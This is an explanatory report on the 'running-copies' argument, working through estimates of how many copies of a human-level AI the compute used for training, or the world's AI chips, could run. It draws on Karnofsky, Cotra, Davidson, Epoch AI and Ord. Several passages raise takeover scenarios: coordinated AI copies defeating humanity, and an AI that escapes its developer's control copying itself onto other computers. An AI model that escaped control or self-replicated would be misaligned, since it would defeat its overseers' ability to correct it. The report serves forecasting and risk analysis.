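# The running-copies argument: how the computing power that trains one human-level AI could run a vast workforce

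## What the argument claims and how it was first calculated

The running-copies argument is that whoever creates the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run copies of it, and so have an enormous workforce almost at once. Human-level AI here means a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person working remotely from a computer can do. Creating such a system would take a huge amount of computing power ("compute"), but using it for a day would take very little. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated that its creator could run several hundred million copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They estimate that one leading developer's compute could sustain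 the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems can do expert-level AI research using about as much compute as today's systems take to run.

### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Training sets the parameters. The model predicts the next token in a passage, then a program measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished parameters to produce output. In this report, a copy is one running session of a trained model, working separately from the others. Starting another copy requires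 more computing power but no new training.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the unit of computing work, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The computing work in a training run is a total, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed and the computing power needed to run a copy are rates, measured in FLOP/s.

Two rules of thumb connect these quantities. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the figure used in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a paper on communication between models. Training takes about 6, because after each prediction the computer must also work backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this second rule to a list of public models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, is a small model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 36 trillion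 tokens, so its training took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A copy of Qwen3-8B that handles three tokens a second, roughly a person's reading pace, processes about 260,000 tokens a day and uses about 4 × 10^15 FLOP. Training the model therefore took about as much computation as running that copy for 400 million days, which is more than a million years.

Training takes only about three times as much compute per token as running a model. Nearly all of the gap between training a model and running one copy of it comes from the amount of data the model processes in training. But all the copies that a company's customers use can together consume more compute than training did, and according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most AI compute already went to running models.

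### The argument in four premises

1. Training the first human-level AI takes far more compute than one copy of it uses in a year.
2. The developer can switch the training computers to running copies.
3. One copy, at the assumed running cost, does about one person's work.
4. The work of many copies adds up, much as the work of many people does.

It follows that a very large workforce exists almost as soon as the first human-level AI does.

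The argument estimates the number of copies by dividing the computing power used for training by the computing power needed to run one copy. A developer that owns its training computers can easily switch them to running copies. One that rents them has to pay the same amount again, but should have little trouble raising the money if it has just demonstrated a human-level AI. It is much less certain that a copy could do a person's work with the assumed amount of computing power, since forecasters have mostly guessed that amount from the human brain. The calculation also doesn't establish whether ten million copies would get ten million people's work done.

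### Karnofsky's numbers

The calculation itself sits in a footnote. Karnofsky supposes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 as a single system, that training it takes about 10^30 FLOP, and that one copy then runs on about 10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing the first number by the second gives the running time that the training budget would buy:

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

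He rounds this to 300 million years. A copy-year is one copy running without pause for one year, so the computing power used for training would be enough for about 300 million copy-years. In the main text, he describes this as "several hundred million copies for about a year each".

That phrase is easy to misread as the number of copies the training computers could run at once, which depends on how long training took. Suppose training took 100 days, which is realistic, since Chan and colleagues put current training runs at up to three months or more. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the computers must have run at about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s. At 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, they could run about 1.2 billion copies at once, provided they work as efficiently when running copies as when training. Those copies would use up the 317 million copy-years in another 100 days, but the computers could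 keep running them after that. If the developer had spread the same training over a full year on fewer machines, those machines could run 317 million copies at once.

Karnofsky says his smaller figure is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. It is also roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he takes to be about 5 billion. The 1.2 billion simultaneous copies in the 100-day example would be about a quarter of that population.

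Karnofsky calls this "just a starting point", because it counts only the resources that went into training. Copies that do human-level work can earn money, and their operators can use it to buy or rent more hardware, which he thinks could quickly bring the population into the billions. The copies can also research how to use computing power more efficiently, so that the same hardware can run more copies, which can then do more research. The developer could also run fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, and Karnofsky expects their total output to be at least that of several hundred million human-like copies.

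He concludes from this that AI systems no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity if they coordinated to do so, simply because they would rival humans in number and resources. He sets aside whether they would want to, and critics dispute whether such numbers would give them that much power.

### Where the inputs came from

Both inputs come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one with an economic effect at least as large as the industrial revolution's. She used biological reference points, including the computing done by a human brain, by a brain over a lifetime, and by all animal brains over evolution. Karnofsky acknowledges that he reads the report more literally than it was meant, since Cotra was setting rough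 bounds and did not predict that such an AI would come out of one massive training run.

In her main approach Cotra calculates the training cost as a product:

$$\text{training FLOP} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{subjective second}} \times \frac{\text{subjective seconds}}{\text{horizon}} \times \text{number of horizons}$$

A subjective second is the amount of experience a person takes in during one second. A horizon is the stretch of experience a model must go through before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. This might be a second or less for predicting the next word, and months for running a business. The number of horizons is how many of these stretches training requires, and it grows with the size of the model. By her scaling rule, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many.

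The first factor is the computing power needed to run the model at human speed. It cancels when Karnofsky divides the computing power used for training by the computing power needed to run a copy, leaving the total experience the model had in training. His 300 million copy-years are, in effect, the assumption that the AI learned from 300 million years of experience.

In one of her own smaller-scale examples, Cotra estimates that a model able to pick up an unfamiliar video game in an hour might run on 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and take 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The training compute could therefore run a single copy for 2 × 10^14 subjective seconds, or about six million years of play. When the rule of thumb for training a language model is divided by the one for running it, the number of parameters cancels, so the compute used to train a model on any quantity of text could run it over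 three times that quantity.

The number of copies therefore depends on how much experience the first human-level AI will need, and Cotra's scenarios differ very widely on this. The table calculates copy-years by dividing her median estimates of training compute (for 2020 algorithms) by the compute needed to run one copy for a year.

| Assumption | Training (FLOP) | Running (FLOP/s) | Copy-years |
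|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10^24 | 10^15 | about 30 |
| The same, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 10^15 | about 30,000 |
| Short horizons (median 32 seconds) | 10^31 | 10^16 | about 30 million |
| Karnofsky's figures | 10^30 | 10^14 | about 300 million |
| Medium horizons (median 9 hours) | 3 × 10^34 | 10^16 | about 100 billion |
| Long horizons (median one year) | 10^38 | 10^16 | about 300 trillion |

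Karnofsky describes his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s as a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, which is true of her estimate for the human brain, 10^15. Her central estimate for the AI model is 10^16, a hundred times his figure. He also writes that her central assumptions would make the number of copies larger. They give far more copies than his calculation with medium or long horizons, but only about a tenth as many with short horizons.

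The first row covers an AI that could learn its trade from as much experience as a person needs. A person reaches peak productivity after roughly 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, that makes 10^24 FLOP for a whole upbringing and education. The same amount of computing power would run the trained AI for only about 30 copy-years, roughly what a small office produces in a year. The argument therefore depends on AI models learning much less efficiently than people do. The more experience a model needs, the more copies its training compute can later run, so an advance that let models learn from much less would shrink the workforce.

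Cotra doubted that a lifetime's worth of compute would be enough. Models in 2020 already needed far more data than a person does. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Evolution may also have built a good deal into babies before they start learning. And if 10^24 FLOP were enough, she reasoned, some company would already have spent the money. Even for this hypothesis, she raised her median about a thousandfold. The second row of the table uses that median and assumes the model runs at the brain's rate. Since then, models have tended to use more data. Qwen3-8B, though far smaller than GPT-3, was trained on 120 times as many tokens.

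The finished AI could still learn quickly. Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person, and that giving it this ability might itself take vast amounts of training. The number of copies also depends on how many chips the developer has, not only on how much computation the training used. If a developer bought enough chips for a 10^30 FLOP run, and then found a way to train the same system with a millionth of that computation, it would still own the chips and could run just as many copies on them.

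### Earlier versions of the idea

The main point of Karnofsky's essay is that AI could defeat all of humanity. He calls this point "unoriginal" and thanks Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for discussing it with him. Shulman had been writing about copyable minds for years. One of his papers is about brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer simulations of particular human brains. He pointed out that copies of one saved emulation would start with the same motives and loyalties, so someone could test some copies thoroughly and have grounds to trust the rest, at least until different experiences changed them.

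In October 2010 Shulman and the philosopher Anders Sandberg gave a talk on what would happen if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone knew how to write the software. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), calls the unused capacity a "hardware overhang", which would let many copies run immediately after the breakthrough. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call it "computing overhang" and describe AIs spreading across existing machines until they outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Usage has since drifted, and *Taboo "compute overhang"* warns that neither "compute overhang" nor "hardware overhang" now has an agreed meaning.

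In these older versions, there is spare capacity because hardware keeps improving while the software lags behind. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that if hardware is the limiting factor instead, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford, leaving little for further copies. Karnofsky's calculation avoids this limit by separating the computing power needed for training from the computing power needed to run each copy. A developer may need every machine it can afford to train the system, and still be able to run hundreds of millions of copies on those machines as soon as training ends.

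## How many copies the available chips could run

Karnofsky got his estimate by dividing one guess about the future by another. For today's language models, the two rules of thumb give the ratio. The compute that trained a model with N parameters on D tokens could run it over 6ND/2N, or 3D, tokens. If training lasted T seconds and each copy handles r tokens per second, the training computers can run 3D/(rT) copies at once.

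Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the compute used to train it could process another 108 trillion by running it. Spread over 100 days, that is 12.5 million tokens per second, or 1.25 million copies at ten tokens per second each. A model a thousand times larger, trained on the same text over the same 100 days, would need a thousand times as many chips, and those chips could also run 1.25 million copies of it. Premise 1 holds by a wide margin for any model trained on trillions of tokens, because a copy running at ten tokens per second processes only about 315 million tokens in a year.

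### Where the simple ratio breaks down

The figure of 3D applies when the model learns from existing text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Writing the attempts takes 2N operations per token, and learning from them takes another 6N. If the model learns from everything it writes, training on D tokens takes 8ND operations, enough compute to process 4D tokens later.

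If developers discard most of the attempts, the multiple is higher. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, guesses that OpenAI's GPT-4o had to generate about 16 tokens for each one good enough to train on. Each token kept would then take 38N operations, enough to run the model over 19 tokens. An estimate therefore has to start from total training compute instead of the size of the training text. Dean expected reinforcement learning and similar late-stage training to grow from 40% of OpenAI's training compute in 2024 to 95% by the end of 2027, though he calls this projection a best guess.

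Chips also do less useful arithmetic when they generate text than when they train, which lowers the number of copies they can run. To produce each token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, so its arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting. Operators reduce this waiting by generating text for hundreds of users at once, so that one fetch serves them all. But each session also has its own stored calculations about the text so far (the "KV cache"), which the chip must fetch separately. Dean assumes that OpenAI's chips reach about 10% of their rated arithmetic speed when serving customers, compared with 30–40% for other work. On those figures, the training computers could run only a quarter to a third as many copies as the simple division gives.

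The number of copies depends even more on how much text each one has to keep in view. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, modelled what would happen if the world's newest Nvidia chips all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These chips, the Blackwell generation, made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated how fast they would run the model from their specifications, then corrected the results against 111 benchmark runs, in which the hardware reached about 65% of its rated arithmetic speed and 30% of its rated memory speed.

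With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could write 20 billion tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more like an AI agent working through a large software project, they could write 500 million. If each copy writes ten tokens per second, the chips could run 2 billion copies in the first case and 50 million in the second. The lower number is the better guide, because a copy doing a person's job would probably have to keep a lot of material in its context.

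### Davidson's estimate for GPT-4

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this sort of calculation for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI had not published the inputs, so he used outside estimates. He assumed that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, an average of about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

For the size of the model he used the "Chinchilla" rule, a finding that a fixed training budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², which gives about 5 × 10^11 parameters and a running cost of 10^12 FLOP per token. The rest is division:

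$$\frac{3 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP/s}}{10^{12}\ \text{FLOP per token}} = 3\ \text{million tokens per second}$$

At ten tokens per second per copy, OpenAI could have run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the computers that trained it. Later unofficial estimates suggest that GPT-4 used only about a tenth of its parameters for any one token, so running it took about a third of the computation assumed above, and that its training compute was somewhat lower. Together, these changes raise the number of copies to about 700,000.

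Davidson expected the number to grow tenfold with each generation. He assumed that each new model would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, so training would take 100 times the compute. If training took no longer than before, the developer would need 100 times the computing power, while each copy would need only ten times as much to run. That gave him 3 million copies of a GPT-5 and 30 million of a GPT-6, names he used for two steps up in scale rather than as forecasts of OpenAI's products. Under the 3D rule, the tenfold growth comes entirely from the data. Developers have since trained some models on well over 20 tokens per parameter (4,500 for Qwen3-8B), and a higher ratio of data to parameters means more copies for a given amount of training compute.

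His longer report on takeoff speed, also from 2023, gives a figure as high as 3 trillion. That figure applies after AI systems have done a great deal of research to make software more efficient, so it does not describe what a developer could run when training ends.

Available computing power has grown quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do about 70 such runs in the time GPT-4's original training took. Using Davidson's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy, the site could run nearly 20 million copies of GPT-4.

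### Forecasts for human-level AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made a more aggressive forecast in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected developers to run many millions of human-level AIs, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people, and soon afterwards to run them at ten or more times human speed. Davidson had assumed that each generation would cost ten times as much to run as the last, but Aschenbrenner assumed that the cost per token would stay flat, because OpenAI had charged no more for GPT-4 than it once had for GPT-3.

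The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Finishing that run in 100 days would require computers running at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If the model grows according to the Chinchilla rule, each token takes about 8 × 10^13 FLOP, and the computers can run 28 million copies at ten tokens per second. If each token takes only as much computation as Davidson assumed for GPT-4, they can run 2.3 billion copies at that speed. If each copy instead needs as much computation as a human brain, they can run 23 million copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 230 million at Karnofsky's estimate of 10^14.

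More efficient algorithms add to the workforce only if they mainly reduce the computing power needed to run the AI, so greater efficiency alone doesn't prove Aschenbrenner right. An improvement that reduces the computing power for training and running equally lets someone build human-level AI sooner and on fewer chips, but those chips will run the same number of copies as the larger set would have run without the improvement.

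Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stated premise 2 almost word for word in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and repeated it in January 2026. He wrote that a developer could use the computers that trained a model to run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027.

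Running each copy faster leaves hardware for fewer copies, so those two numbers can't simply be multiplied together. Dean works through an example with 1,000 hypothetical chips of 2027, each with the arithmetic power of 100 Nvidia H100s (the leading AI chip of 2023), running a model with 10 trillion parameters. The parameters take up 5 terabytes of each chip's memory, and the stored calculations for 440 sessions take up another 11. Each session is one copy, so the 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies, each at 45 tokens per second. If the operator instead spreads each instance of the model over ten chips and gives it only ten sessions, the same hardware runs 1,000 copies, each at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls by more than 90%.

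| Forecast | Year | Computing power counted | Copies | Speed of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 2023 | Its training computers | 300,000 | 10 tokens per second |
| Davidson, two generations later | 2023 | Its training computers | 30 million | 10 tokens per second |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | 2024 | Chips for running models when human-level AI arrives | Many millions, perhaps 100 million human-equivalents | Soon 10 or more times human speed |
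| Amodei | 2024 | A training cluster of about 2027 | Millions | 10–100 times human speed |
| Dean, early 2027 | 2025 | 6% of the leading company's computing power | 300,000 | 230 tokens per second |
| Dean, late 2027 | 2025 | 6% of the leading company's computing power | 600,000 | 430 tokens per second |

Dean's summary gives a more optimistic figure for late 2027 than his detailed table, at about a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed. Both figures are small compared with the other estimates because he sets aside only 6% of the company's hardware for running copies. All of the company's chips together could run about 10 million at the same speed. He keeps the share low because AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and he thinks a company with plenty of AI labour would run short of computing power for experiments first. A developer may therefore have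 good reasons not to switch all its computers to running copies, even if it can.

### Which computers to count

Davidson and Amodei count the computers that trained the model. Aschenbrenner counts all the computers available to run it, and a broader estimate could include every AI chip in the world.

Dean estimates that training runs took about 40% of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 and would take about 20% of the leading company's by late 2027, so a company has two and a half to five times the computing power it uses for training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI chips at 10–15% at the end of 2025, or the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Using all the world's AI chips instead of one company's training computers would therefore multiply the number of copies by about 17 to 50.

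Counting only the training computers could understate the number of copies, because the model probably won't stay on them. If someone steals or leaks the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run copies, and an AI that escaped its developer's control might copy itself onto other computers. Ordinary commerce could also spread the model to more chips, since a company that can turn an hour of computing into an hour of skilled work can afford to outbid every other customer of the cloud providers. If two companies have such a system, they will bid against each other, but the chips will run human-level AI whichever wins.

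However, much of the world's computing power is committed under long contracts, and customers need time to decide what to buy from the new system. A government that built human-level AI, or took charge of it, might also refuse to let it run on machines the government did not own. The smaller count then applies until the developer can get more computing power. How much this initial period matters depends on how long it lasts and whether the developer can do anything during it that changes what happens afterwards.

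Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the company rushed to buy computing power with it. It agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Its spending on computing reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, while rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% over the year.

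So a company with fast-growing revenue can outbid others, even for a competitor's chips, but Anthropic took months to double its spending, and some of the extra money went on higher prices. At recent rates, the leading developers would still need years to acquire the rest of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of it at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two started at 20% and grew a third faster than the world total, they would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. A developer with the only human-level AI would presumably have far more money to spend than Anthropic did, so it would probably grow at least this fast.

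The chips a developer would need to run these copies would already be in use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that customers use has been growing about tenfold. It warns that the demand figures are rough, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind them are. Supply may also be growing faster than 3.4-fold for AI agents, the kind of work that matters here. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents had grown nearly twice as much as raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. Still, if demand keeps growing faster than supply, a developer will have to turn away more and more paying customers to run human-level copies for its own purposes.

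### Epoch AI's estimate for chips shipped through 2027

The most detailed recent count covers the whole world and comes from an Epoch AI report by Li, which Li and Bye (2026) summarise in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a special kind whose supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li took projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 they could supply. He then multiplied that by the number of agents one such chip can run at once, where an agent is a copy of a model like those behind the programming tool Claude Code.

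The available chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable current models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could run about 1.9 billion. The choice of model therefore changes the count by a factor of 11 to 58, compared with a factor of about 5 between the low and high estimates for the top models.

Li and Bye convert these numbers into full-time workers by counting hours. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so the top models would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and DeepSeek's would work as many as 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The conversion doesn't account for differences in speed or quality, though agents often work faster than people and the quality of their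 work varies.

Not all the chips will be running by the end of 2027, because data centres take time to build. There may not be enough paying work for them either. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster or prices fall, many of those agents will have no paying work.

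The relevant number for the running-copies argument is much smaller than the world total, because it covers only one developer's chips. A developer with OpenAI's 2025 share of the world's chips (10–15%) could run about 3 to 26 million agents on the top models. If it used 40% of its chips for training, those chips alone could run about 1 to 10 million. That fits Amodei's figure of "millions" for about 2027. Running Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would take roughly the computing power of the training run he imagined for 2036. At 10^30 FLOP, that run is five times the size of the largest that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

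## How much computing one human-level worker needs

Most of the counts so far assume that a copy writing about ten tokens per second does one person's work. This is premise 3, and there is little evidence for it. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity that does the work of one full-time person. That might be a fraction of a copy if the model works quickly and gets things right, or several copies if it needs many attempts. Forecasters have used three methods to estimate how much computing such a worker needs, and their estimates for the same chips differ by a factor of up to 800.

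### Three ways to price a worker

The oldest way to estimate this is to match the computing power of the human brain. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, concluded in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* converts this into an hourly cost. An Nvidia A100 chip rented for about $1 an hour and did about 10^14 FLOP/s in practice, so ten of them could supply a brain's worth of computation for about $10 an hour. The true figure depends heavily on the software, and nobody knows whether the first human-level AI will use its operations better or worse than a brain does.

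A second way is to match the speed of human thought. Epoch AI estimates this at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, which is 8.4 tokens per second. The usual assumption of ten tokens per second is therefore close to human thinking speed. This comparison treats a token of the model's output as worth a token of a person's thinking, which underestimates the model on some tasks and overestimates it on others. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, can translate a passage with far fewer tokens than a person would use thinking about it, but it needs many more for programming tasks.

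The third way is to count the tokens a model spends on a job that takes a person a known time. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has timed people on a set of software tasks, such as debugging a program. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times as many as a day at thinking speed. This is the best of the three measures because it is based on finished work. But it only covers tasks the model can already do, and METR's are mostly about software.

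### What OpenAI's chips could do in 2025

In October 2025 Epoch AI applied all three measures to the chips OpenAI used to run its models. It estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. If those chips reached 5–30% of their rated speed, they could do about 10^25 FLOP a day.

Epoch AI then estimated the number of tokens produced each day in two ways. First, it guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP and the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, it made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion after adding a quarter for business customers. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion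 tokens a day.

| Measure | Cost of one worker for a day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's processing rate | 10^15 FLOP/s for 24 hours | about 100,000 |
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| Tokens spent on timed tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch AI used the two token-based measures to estimate a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The estimate covers only the work that GPT-5 could do. Epoch AI did not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million people, since there were many tasks that the model could not do with any amount of computing.

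Epoch AI describes the brain-based figure as around 500 times smaller than its own, but its numbers, 100,000 and seven million, differ by a factor of about 70. Part of this gap comes from working hours, because the brain calculation assumes each worker runs around the clock while the others assume an eight-hour day. With an eight-hour day, the same chips could run about 350,000 brains, and the gap would shrink to about twentyfold.

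At human thinking speed, GPT-5 would need about 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, hundreds of times less than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. At the rate it uses tokens on METR's tasks, it would need between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Karnofsky's assumption of 10^14 FLOP/s per copy is near the top of that range, so by this measure he did not underestimate the computing power each copy needs. But GPT-5 was not a human-level AI, and a system that can do all of a person's job may need much more.

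### Why a training run buys fewer workers than Karnofsky expected

These rates convert the compute used in a training run into years of work. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024, which are dense (they use all their parameters for every token), on about 15 trillion tokens. By the 3D rule, the compute that trained one of them could run it over 45 trillion tokens. A person thinking for 250 working days a year gets through 60 million tokens, so that compute is enough for 750,000 worker-years. At the task-based rate, a worker-year takes 200 million to 2 billion tokens, and the same compute is enough for only 22,500 to 225,000 worker-years.

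| Training data | Running budget | Worker-years at thinking speed | Worker-years at the task-based rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 45 trillion tokens | 750,000 | 22,500–225,000 |
| 36 trillion tokens (Qwen3-8B, 2025) | 108 trillion tokens | 1.8 million | 54,000–540,000 |

Neither model could do a person's job, and the task-based rate is GPT-5's. The table shows only how much work the amount of computing used for training could do if the model were good enough, not how many workers the computers could run at once. If training on 15 trillion tokens took 100 days, the same computers could run about 2.7 million workers at once at thinking speed, or 82,000 to 820,000 at the task-based rate.

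Karnofsky's copies never stop, so his 317 million copy-years come to about 1.4 billion working years of 2,000 hours, nearly 1,900 times the 750,000 above. The computing needed to run each copy cancels out, so the difference comes from how much experience the model gets in training. A person thinking without pause would need about 56,000 years to get through 15 trillion tokens. Under the 3D rule, Karnofsky's copy-years imply a model that learned from about 106 million years of experience, or about 28 quadrillion tokens at the same thinking speed. Cotra's formula gives about 300 million years, because it assumes that a second of training takes no more computing than a second of running.

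Reinforcement learning could close some of the gap, since it lets a model generate its own experience. If the 15 trillion tokens of text accounted for only 5% of the training compute, as Dean's projection for late 2027 implies, the compute budget would be 20 times larger, enough for 15 million worker-years at thinking speed. That is still about a hundredth of Karnofsky's total. Using the task-based rate instead would divide that figure by 3 to 33.

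### Memory sets a lower limit

All these conversions count arithmetic, but a chip can run out of memory first. Suppose the model's parameters take up P bytes, each of n sessions has a KV cache of K bytes, and the chip can read B bytes per second. Adding one token to every session means reading P + nK bytes, so the chip's output across all sessions can be at most

$$\frac{nB}{P + nK}\ \text{tokens per second}$$

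With few sessions, reading the parameters takes most of the time, so adding another session barely slows the others. As the operator adds more, reading the caches comes to take most of the time, and total output approaches a limit of B/K. Faster arithmetic doesn't raise that limit. K ordinarily grows in proportion to the length of the text a session keeps in context, so ten times as much context cuts the limit to a tenth.

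Memory size also directly limits the number of sessions. In Dean's example of a 2027 chip, 440 sessions share 11 terabytes, or 25 gigabytes each. If every copy had to keep four times as much text in memory, the chip would have room for only 110 copies. Developers can fit more by compressing the caches or moving parts of them to cheaper memory, but someone who has been in a job for a year draws on a lot of material, and a copy doing the same job needs access to that material too.

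Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers accounts for memory only indirectly, by assuming that the chips reach a certain fraction of their rated speed. Epoch AI notes that a better model would count OpenAI's total memory bandwidth. Its October 2026 estimate of how many agents the world's chips could run starts from memory supply.

### Buying ability with running compute

A more serious objection is that developers now make models more capable partly by using more computing power on each task. Until 2024, they relied mostly on more pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Then OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better the longer it reasons. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, points out that this kind of progress weakens the running-copies argument. If a developer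 reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times as much computing power to run the model on each task, its computers can take on only 1% as many tasks on the day the model is ready.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two routes, in which one order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of running compute}$$

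By this rule, matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take about 720 times as much running compute per task. A developer that got this improvement from longer reasoning, without adding chips, could therefore run only about 1/720 as many copies. In Davidson's forecast, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in training compute let the developer run ten times as many copies.

Ord also expects the first human-level systems to cost more. Each tenfold increase in running compute can raise the cost of using a system by up to ten times. According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the engineer would be paid $50 to $100. Reasoning could therefore become 5 to 100 times more expensive before the model lost its price advantage. Ord suggests that if costs rose further, there might be a period when human-level AI existed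 but cost more than the people it could replace. Researchers could study it and governments could see it demonstrated before it had much effect on the economy. Karnofsky expects the copies to quickly pay for more hardware, but they couldn't during this period because each copy would lose money.

It is uncertain how much training compute a developer can replace with running compute. Earlier work by Epoch AI suggests that a tenfold increase in either can substitute for roughly a tenfold increase in the other, though typically only over a few orders of magnitude. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise finds that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens. A weak model won't become human-level just by reasoning for longer. But a developer in a hurry has good reason to make the substitution where it can, because it can use more running compute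 on a model it already has, while more training takes months. The first system to reach human level will probably only just do so, with a lot of reasoning.

In 2023, Davidson expected AI to be cheaper than people by the time it could do their work, based on the $10 brain estimate, but he added that a system might be very expensive to run when it first became able to do a valuable task. He also distinguished between AI that can perform a task and AI that can fully automate it, which requires enough compute to run replacements for everyone who does it. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work would automate very little if there were only enough chips for one copy. In his model, the world's computers are typically "not too far off" running a billion human-level AIs when the first one finishes training. That is fewer than the number of human workers, but the number of AIs usually passes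 10 billion in under two years because AI speeds up research on chips and software.

### How fast running costs fall

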